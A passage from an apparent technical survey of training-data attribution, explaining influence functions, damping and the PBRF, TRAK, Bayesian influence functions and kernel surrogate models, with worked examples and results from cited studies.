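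Redescending losses reverse the pattern. Under the loss (1 + eᵛ)⁻², a mislabelled example with margin −5 has a slope of −0.013, and a correctly labelled one with margin 2 has a slope of −0.025. If the responses at the two inputs are equal, the mislabelled example has less than a third of the self-influence of the correct one. Under the logistic loss, it would have about 70 times as much at the same margins. Low self-influence can thus mean that the model fits the example well or that it has stopped fitting it. The loss value distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.99 for the mislabelled example and 0.01 for the correct one, so self-influence under a redescending loss should be read alongside the loss value.

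Li and Bradic look for outliers by counting mistakes instead of using derivatives. They generated 2,000 points with ten features, added heavy-tailed noise to the features of some of them, and ran boosting for 800 rounds. They flagged every point that the algorithm misclassified more than 600 times. When fewer than 15% of the points were noisy, over 99% of the points flagged using their redescending loss were true outliers, compared with about 31% for AdaBoost. AdaBoost keeps raising the weight of points it gets wrong, so it ends up fitting many outliers.

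These percentages measure what share of flagged points were outliers, so a method could score well while missing most outliers. The noise was also in the features, whereas the other tests corrupted labels. A kernel learner has no boosting rounds to count over, so the nearest equivalent is to check which training examples have negative margins in the final fit.

### The same example under different settings

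All these scores depend on λ, the kernel and the loss as well as on the data. In the three-point row, the response between A and C is negative for nλ below 1.04 and positive above it. Removing A raises the prediction at C by 0.05 when nλ = 0.1 but lowers it by 0.02 when nλ = 2. An explanation that lists A as lowering the prediction at C is therefore correct only for some values of λ. If two settings perform about equally well in cross-validation, it makes sense to compute the list of influential examples for both and rely on those that have the same place in each.

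Rankings can also change when the data change slightly. For their CIFAR-10 model, Li and colleagues computed intervals for how far each score could move under small shifts in the data distribution. With these intervals, they could certify 68.7% of the pairwise rankings as stable.

### Near-duplicates hide each other

Suppose a training set contains m copies of an example with input x₀ and output 2, and no other example is near x₀. With squared loss, a Gaussian kernel and nλ = 0.5, removing one copy has the following effect.

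| Copies | Prediction at x₀ | Share of each copy | Drop when one copy is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 1.600 | 0.800 | 0.267 |
| 5 | 1.818 | 0.364 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 1.905 | 0.190 | 0.010 |

With ten copies, removing any one barely changes the prediction, yet removing all ten lowers it from 1.905 to zero. The drops from removing each copy separately add up to only about a twentieth of that. *Integrated Influence* (2025) describes the general problem that leaving out one example removes only the information that no other example shares.

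Self-influence can also understate privacy risk. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) computed the influence of all training examples on each other for a small language model. Examples with near-duplicates had much lower self-influence, even though the model had memorised them so well that they were nearly extractable. The full set of influence scores was more informative, and the same kind of analysis revealed near-duplicates among the CIFAR-10 images. With a Gaussian kernel, near-duplicates are easier to find because the Gram matrix entry for a pair of them is close to 1.

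A natural alternative is to remove the whole group at once. For squared loss, the group's Newton step gives the exact effect, but it requires choosing the group first and doing a separate inversion for each group. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) propose a correction that needs less computation. They keep the summed influence as the estimate of how the parameters move, and expand the test loss to second order around the old fit. This adds a term for every pair of examples in the group, which is positive when the two move the model in similar directions. For logistic regression, they show that similar examples overlap if they have the same label and complement each other if they have different labels.

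They compared their estimates with actual retraining on six combinations of data and model, from logistic regression to a small image network, and deliberately chose groups of similar examples. In all six, their estimates had a higher rank correlation with the true effect than summed influence did, by up to 0.67.

An estimate can rank groups better and still get the sizes of their effects wrong. For a test example at x₀ with output 2, removing all five copies described above raises the squared loss from 0.03 to 4. Summed influence predicts a rise of 0.06, and adding the pairwise term increases this to 0.09. The pairwise term corrects only for how the loss responds to a change in the fit, but nearly all of the error is in the estimate of that change, which still uses the curvature of the full sample. The five copies supply most of that curvature.

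Redundancy also matters in a ranked list, since the ten most helpful examples may be ten versions of the same thing. Heo and colleagues found that this hurt performance when they used influence scores to select 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The examples with the highest individual influence gave an average result of 57.3 over seven tasks, worse than the 63.0 from a random selection. Selecting with the pairwise term, which penalises similarity to examples already chosen, gave 66.9.

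### Whether the list explains the model

An influence score describes how a prediction would change if the training data were different. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) contrasts this with attempts to understand a model's internal workings. Those workings are easy to inspect in a kernel learner, because the model adds up kernel terms that anyone can print. For a neural network, a list of influential examples does not show what the network computed from them.

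The score is also reliable only when the model changes little. Koh and Liang asked how all the patients from one hospital affect a model, but left the question open for this reason. Kernel learners do have the advantage that, with a convex loss, the same data always give the same fit, so the effect of removing an example is a definite number. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that in deep learning, random initialisation and batching can produce different models from the same data.

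*Under the Influence* is the most direct recent test of whether such lists contain what a reader would expect. The study trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, it trained one model on all the data and another on the data without the sentences containing it. It then took the test questions that only the first model got right and counted how many of the ten most influential sentences contained the property.

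With the best of three approximations, the proportion reached 86% for sentences like "there are few cars" and 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts it was at most 35%. Plain keyword search did better than influence on reflexive pronouns, with 100%, but worse on facts.

Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, for example Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. The scores may still be correct, because mentions of a single name are far more common and the model may have learned much of its answer from them. But the list usually does not contain the sentence that states the fact.

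These tests compare scores with retraining or with known properties of the data, but they do not measure whether the lists help people to understand or correct a model. In their experiments on wrong labels, Koh and Liang simulated the person checking the labels, as did Yeh and colleagues.

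## Whether the kernel results carry over to neural networks

With a convex loss and λ > 0, a kernel learner has exactly one minimiser. A solver can find it to machine precision from any starting point, and the curvature there is at least 2λ in every direction. A trained neural network usually has none of these properties. Training normally stops before the gradient reaches zero, the Hessian often has zero or negative eigenvalues, and the result depends on the random starting weights and the order of the data. Researchers still compute influence for networks using the same formula with a few modifications.

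### Many solutions with the same predictions

The Hessian can lack an inverse even in a network with just two parameters, u and v, that predicts uv at a single input. Suppose the training data are the ten outputs used earlier, which average 2. With squared loss and no penalty, every pair with uv = 2 is a global minimum. These pairs form curves along which the loss is constant, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue at each of them. Gradient descent with small steps keeps u² − v² almost constant, so the starting values determine where on a curve training ends.

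Large networks have many such directions. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, mention the scaling symmetry of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights changes the parameters but not the network's predictions.

A penalty on the squared weights can restore positive curvature. Geertsema and Geertsema used such a penalty to train small networks with one hidden layer on three tabular data sets. The smallest eigenvalue of the exact Hessian was positive each time, between 0.0001 and 0.0009, so the curvature condition held at the fit. But the minimum is not unique, since swapping two hidden units gives another minimum with the same predictions.

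### Damping and the question it answers

The usual repair is damping, which adds a constant κ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian before inverting it. The penalty of a kernel learner does the same with 2λ. Damping alone fails if some eigenvalue is below −κ, so most people also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix

G = (1/n) Σ L″_i ∇f(x_i)∇f(x_i)ᵀ,

where ∇f is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the parameters. G leaves out the second derivatives of the network itself, and for a convex loss it has no negative eigenvalues. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) and *Steering by Influence* (2026) both use a damped Gauss–Newton matrix for language models.

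The penalty λ helps determine the fitted function, whereas κ enters only after training, so changing κ changes the influence scores but not the model. The scores can also differ between networks that make the same predictions. For example, in the two-parameter case with κ = 1, upweighting the output of 6 raises the prediction at a rate of 3.56 if u = v = √2, and 3.88 if u = 4 and v = 0.5.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the damped formula estimates. Let θˢ be the trained parameters, whether or not training has converged. To remove example j, minimise

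(1/n) Σ D_i(θ) − (1/n) L(y_j, f(x_j; θ)) + (κ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

Here D_i is the loss on example i minus its first-order approximation around the trained prediction. For squared loss, D_i is the squared difference between the new and old predictions. The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to their old values, the second cancels the pull of example j, and the third keeps the parameters close to θˢ. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The damped formula is the PBRF's first-order approximation.

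For a kernel learner with the same choice κ = 2λ, the PBRF is the refit without example j. This follows from writing each training loss as its first-order approximation plus D_i and expanding the penalty around the fitted function. At an exact minimiser the first-order terms cancel, and the remaining terms are those of the PBRF. In a network whose training stopped early, the first-order terms do not cancel, and κ need not match any penalty used in training.

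Bae and colleagues split the discrepancy between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Three arise because influence estimates approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which differs from retraining in three ways. It starts from the trained weights instead of fresh ones, penalises movement away from them, and leaves out the effect of further training. If the model had not finished training, further training can improve its fit to all the data, which has little to do with the deleted example. The other two parts are errors in estimating the PBRF, one from the linear approximation and one from solving the linear system inexactly. The first three parts made up most of the discrepancy in every kind of neural network they tested, while all five were small for logistic regression with a squared-norm penalty.

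The table gives the correlation between influence estimates and three other calculations of the change in test loss, for networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
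| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 random examples deleted per network, one at a time, chance alone could easily produce a correlation of 0.3 in either direction. The agreement with the PBRF is much too strong to be explained by chance, but it is weaker for rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.52 for LeNet.

Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, but it does not show what a retrained network would predict. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, therefore interprets influence as the trained model's response to extra weight on a sentence. The estimates were still of some use for predicting the effects of retraining. *Under the Influence* reports that removing the most influential of the sentences that lacked the construction being tested lowered accuracy more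 than removing an equally large random set.

### A kernel made of gradients

Damped Gauss–Newton influence has an exact kernel interpretation. Near the trained parameters, approximate the network by

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θˢ) + ∇f(x; θˢ) · (θ − θˢ).

This model is linear in θ, so apart from a fixed offset it is a kernel learner with feature map Φ(x) = ∇f(x; θˢ). Its kernel, k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θˢ) · ∇f(x′; θˢ), is a neural tangent kernel, though attribution methods take the gradients after training rather than at the initial weights, as in the original theory. With this feature map, G + κ·identity is the curvature operator S with 2λ = κ, and the damped influence of an example is the kernel learner's upweighting derivative.

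In the two-parameter network, the kernel between the input and itself is u² + v². It equals 4 for the first solution and 16.25 for the second, which is why their damped rates differ.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on how far the parameters move. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that any architecture behaves linearly throughout training in suitable limits, such as infinite width, and cites evidence that fine-tuning of language models is also nearly linear. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) points out that training from scratch at ordinary widths often changes the gradients. A kernel fixed at the start then misses much of what the network learns.

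In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) measured the error of linearising trained models. The average relative error was 1.0% on CIFAR-10, 2.4% on modular arithmetic and 0.5% for in-context learning, in which a language model learns from examples in its prompt. These errors are small for predicting a model's output, but they can still be larger than the effect of one training example, which is typically of order 1/n.

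Linearisation can even give the wrong derivative. The exact Hessian contains the term (1/n) Σ L′_i ∇²f(x_i), which G omits. This term vanishes if every training loss has zero slope, but otherwise it can change an example's influence, even when the change in the example's weight is arbitrarily small. In Geertsema and Geertsema's tabular networks, influence computed with a damped Gauss–Newton matrix had a negative R² on all three data sets, so it predicted shifts in the outputs worse than a constant would.

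### TRAK and the cost of its shortcuts

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) builds a widely used attribution method on this kernel. They linearise the trained network, which turns a classifier into a logistic regression on its gradients. A gradient has one entry per parameter, possibly billions, so they multiply it by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector. They then apply the Newton-step formula without its leverage correction, which they found made little difference, average over several models trained on random subsets of the data, and set small scores to zero. The formula contains no λ, and the matrix in it can be invertible without damping if the shortened vectors have fewer entries than there are training examples.

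"TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale" evaluated its method by drawing 100 random halves of the training data and training five networks on each. For each test example, it predicted a network's output by adding up the scores of the training examples in that network's half. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs. TRAK did about as well as a method that needs thousands of retrained models, with less than a hundredth of the computation on average, and much better than earlier influence estimates. However, the LDS tests predictions about removing half the data, which is very different from removing one example.

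Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, examined the individual steps for a training example's influence on its own prediction and on an unrelated test example. They proved that in both cases the linearisation error can be as large as the influence itself, up to a constant factor, whereas the Newton step adds a much smaller error. The influence on the example's own prediction is still much larger than the influence on the unrelated example.

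Shortening the gradients from d entries to k can destroy this separation, because it multiplies influence on the example's own prediction by about k/d but influence on unrelated predictions by about √(k/d), which is a smaller reduction. The table shows the effect in a simulated problem with three classes and d = 200. The ratio in the table is the 5% quantile of influence on the example's own prediction divided by the 95% quantile of influence on unrelated predictions, so a value below 1 means that the two groups overlap.

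| Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Actual removal | 1.66 |
| Linearised network | 1.49 |
| Linearised network with Newton step | 1.49 |
| Gradients shortened to 150 entries | 1.42 |
| Shortened to 100 | 1.11 |
| Shortened to 50 | 0.89 |
| Shortened to 20 | 0.42 |

Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK can find the most influential examples but does not preserve the exact ranking. Their main theorems apply only to models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most modern networks. However, they found the same pattern in experiments on CIFAR-10.

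### A controlled test on language models

The hit rates given earlier for grammar and facts come from *Under the Influence*, a November 2026 study. It compares pairs of models trained with and without the relevant sentences. All the models have the GPT-2 architecture, and both models in a pair start from the same initial weights. The drop in accuracy without those sentences shows how much a model relied on them.

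Filtering reduced accuracy from 86% to 54% at the largest scale for words such as "anymore", which normally require a negative context. For facts on Wikipedia, it reduced accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%, and only 261 facts qualified for the influence test. The researchers then scored about five million training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct test sentence than an incorrect alternative.

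The study compared three approximations to the curvature. GradSim replaces it with the identity, which for a kernel learner corresponds to a very large λ. TrackStar uses averaged products of gradients, and K-FAC approximates each layer's curvature by combining two smaller matrices. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions and TrackStar did best on facts, while GradSim was consistently the weakest. This fits the kernel theory, in which the position factor depends on how much the other data resist a change.

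The study did not remove the top-ranked sentences and retrain, so its hit rates measure relevance rather than how accurately it predicted effects. It also scaled all gradients to the same length. This scaling would erase the size of the residual factor in a kernel learner, and here it favoured very short texts. Among the ten most influential sentences for Wikipedia facts, 22% had no finite verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." A missed fact could therefore be due to the scaling or the approximate curvature. All the results come from one training run per setting and one type of architecture.

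### Averaging over nearby parameters

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the Hessian. Instead of a single parameter vector, they consider a probability distribution over parameters near the trained ones, with density proportional to

exp(−n[average loss + (κ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²]).

The influence of example i on a quantity q(θ), such as the loss on a test example, is then the derivative of the expected value of q with respect to the weight of example i's loss ℓ_i in the total. Differentiating the density brings down a factor −ℓ_i, and differentiating its normalising constant subtracts the mean. The result is

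influence = −Cov(ℓ_i, q).

If two losses tend to rise and fall together as the parameters vary, extra weight on one example lowers the expected loss on the other. Near a minimum with positive curvature, the parameter distribution is approximately Gaussian, and its covariance is the inverse of the damped Hessian, divided by n. To leading order, the formula then gives the classical damped influence. The formula is still well defined when the Hessian is singular, because it doesn't require inverting a matrix.

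Kreer and colleagues estimate the covariance by taking many noisy gradient steps around θˢ and recording the losses. This suits a small number of test examples, or scores for individual words, but each draw requires evaluating the model on every example of interest. In retraining experiments, the method matched the best classical approximations. The sampling can be biased in a singular model, and the result depends on κ and on a temperature setting, which they have no firm rule for choosing.

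In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) used this covariance to follow influence during training. Their small network learned to separate animals from plants before it separated mammals from birds. The example "dog" first improved performance on "sparrow" and later worsened it, and retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern. If a kernel learner has a unique minimiser, an example's influence on the converged fit does not depend on the course of training.

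With the minus sign removed, the covariance is a kernel, because any covariance between losses is an inner product. Adam and colleagues use it to measure which inputs a network processes similarly. In a network trained on both addition and division modulo 97, it separated the two tasks into clusters.

### Training as a random draw

A second response keeps the classical formula but changes what it is meant to predict. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as a random draw from a distribution of models, and define influence as the change in that distribution's mean, its variance or the distribution as a whole when an example is removed. In a one-dimensional regression, removing one point moved the average prediction most, while removing a different point changed the whole distribution most and made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

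Leave-one-out retraining has been described as a valid but noisy way to measure one example's effect. Suppose removing an example shifts a prediction by a hundredth of the prediction's standard deviation across training runs. Estimating this shift with a standard error half its size takes 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without. Training noise may therefore explain part of the weak correlations that Bae and colleagues found between influence estimates and retraining results.

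Mlodozeniec and colleagues differentiate through every step of stochastic gradient descent to justify the classical formula without assuming convexity. They prove that if training converges to local minima, this derivative approaches the influence formula with a pseudoinverse, plus a component along flat directions. The pseudoinverse inverts the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian and ignores the others. The proof requires that step sizes shrink, that training converges fast enough, that the nonzero eigenvalues stay away from zero, and that an example's loss does not push the parameters along flat directions. The two-parameter network meets the last condition, and the pseudoinverse gives a rate of 4 at every minimum, whereas with damping the rate depended on u and v.

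In a test on concrete-strength data, the correlation between the two calculations reached about 90% late in training. The theorem does not guarantee such agreement if training stops early or ends at a saddle point.

### Kernels that compare subsets of the data

Kernel surrogate models also use kernel ridge regression, but to predict the result of a training run, such as the test loss, from a list of zeros and ones that records which parts of the data were used. The kernel therefore compares subsets of data. For two lists s and s′, Zhang, Duan and Zhang use the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖s − s′‖²), where the squared distance is the number of training tasks included in one subset but not the other. An influence function for the surrogate would measure how one training run affects the surrogate, not how one training example affects the network.

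Unlike a linear surrogate, a kernel surrogate can let the effect of one part depend on which others are present. In the case with two copies of an example and nλ = 0.5, the prediction is 0 with neither copy, 1.333 with one and 1.600 with both. A linear surrogate fitted to all four subsets gives each copy a coefficient of 0.8, three times the effect of removing one copy from the full data. A Gaussian kernel surrogate with a small penalty can fit all four results almost exactly.

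Zhang and colleagues prove that linear surrogates and influence functions approximately agree when such interactions are weak. In their experiments, kernel surrogates had a 25% higher correlation with leave-one-out retraining than linear surrogates and influence functions did. To reduce computation, they estimate the result for each subset from a linearised network instead of retraining, so any error in that approximation also affects the surrogate.

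*Structured Kernel Surrogate Models for Multimodal Attribution* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to data that combine, for example, images and text. Its kernel compares subsets by which examples they include and which parts of each example they keep. On two collections of tasks, the method's LDS was on average 50.1% and 65.6% higher than the strongest competitor's. The competitors included influence functions, TRAK and the Bayesian version.
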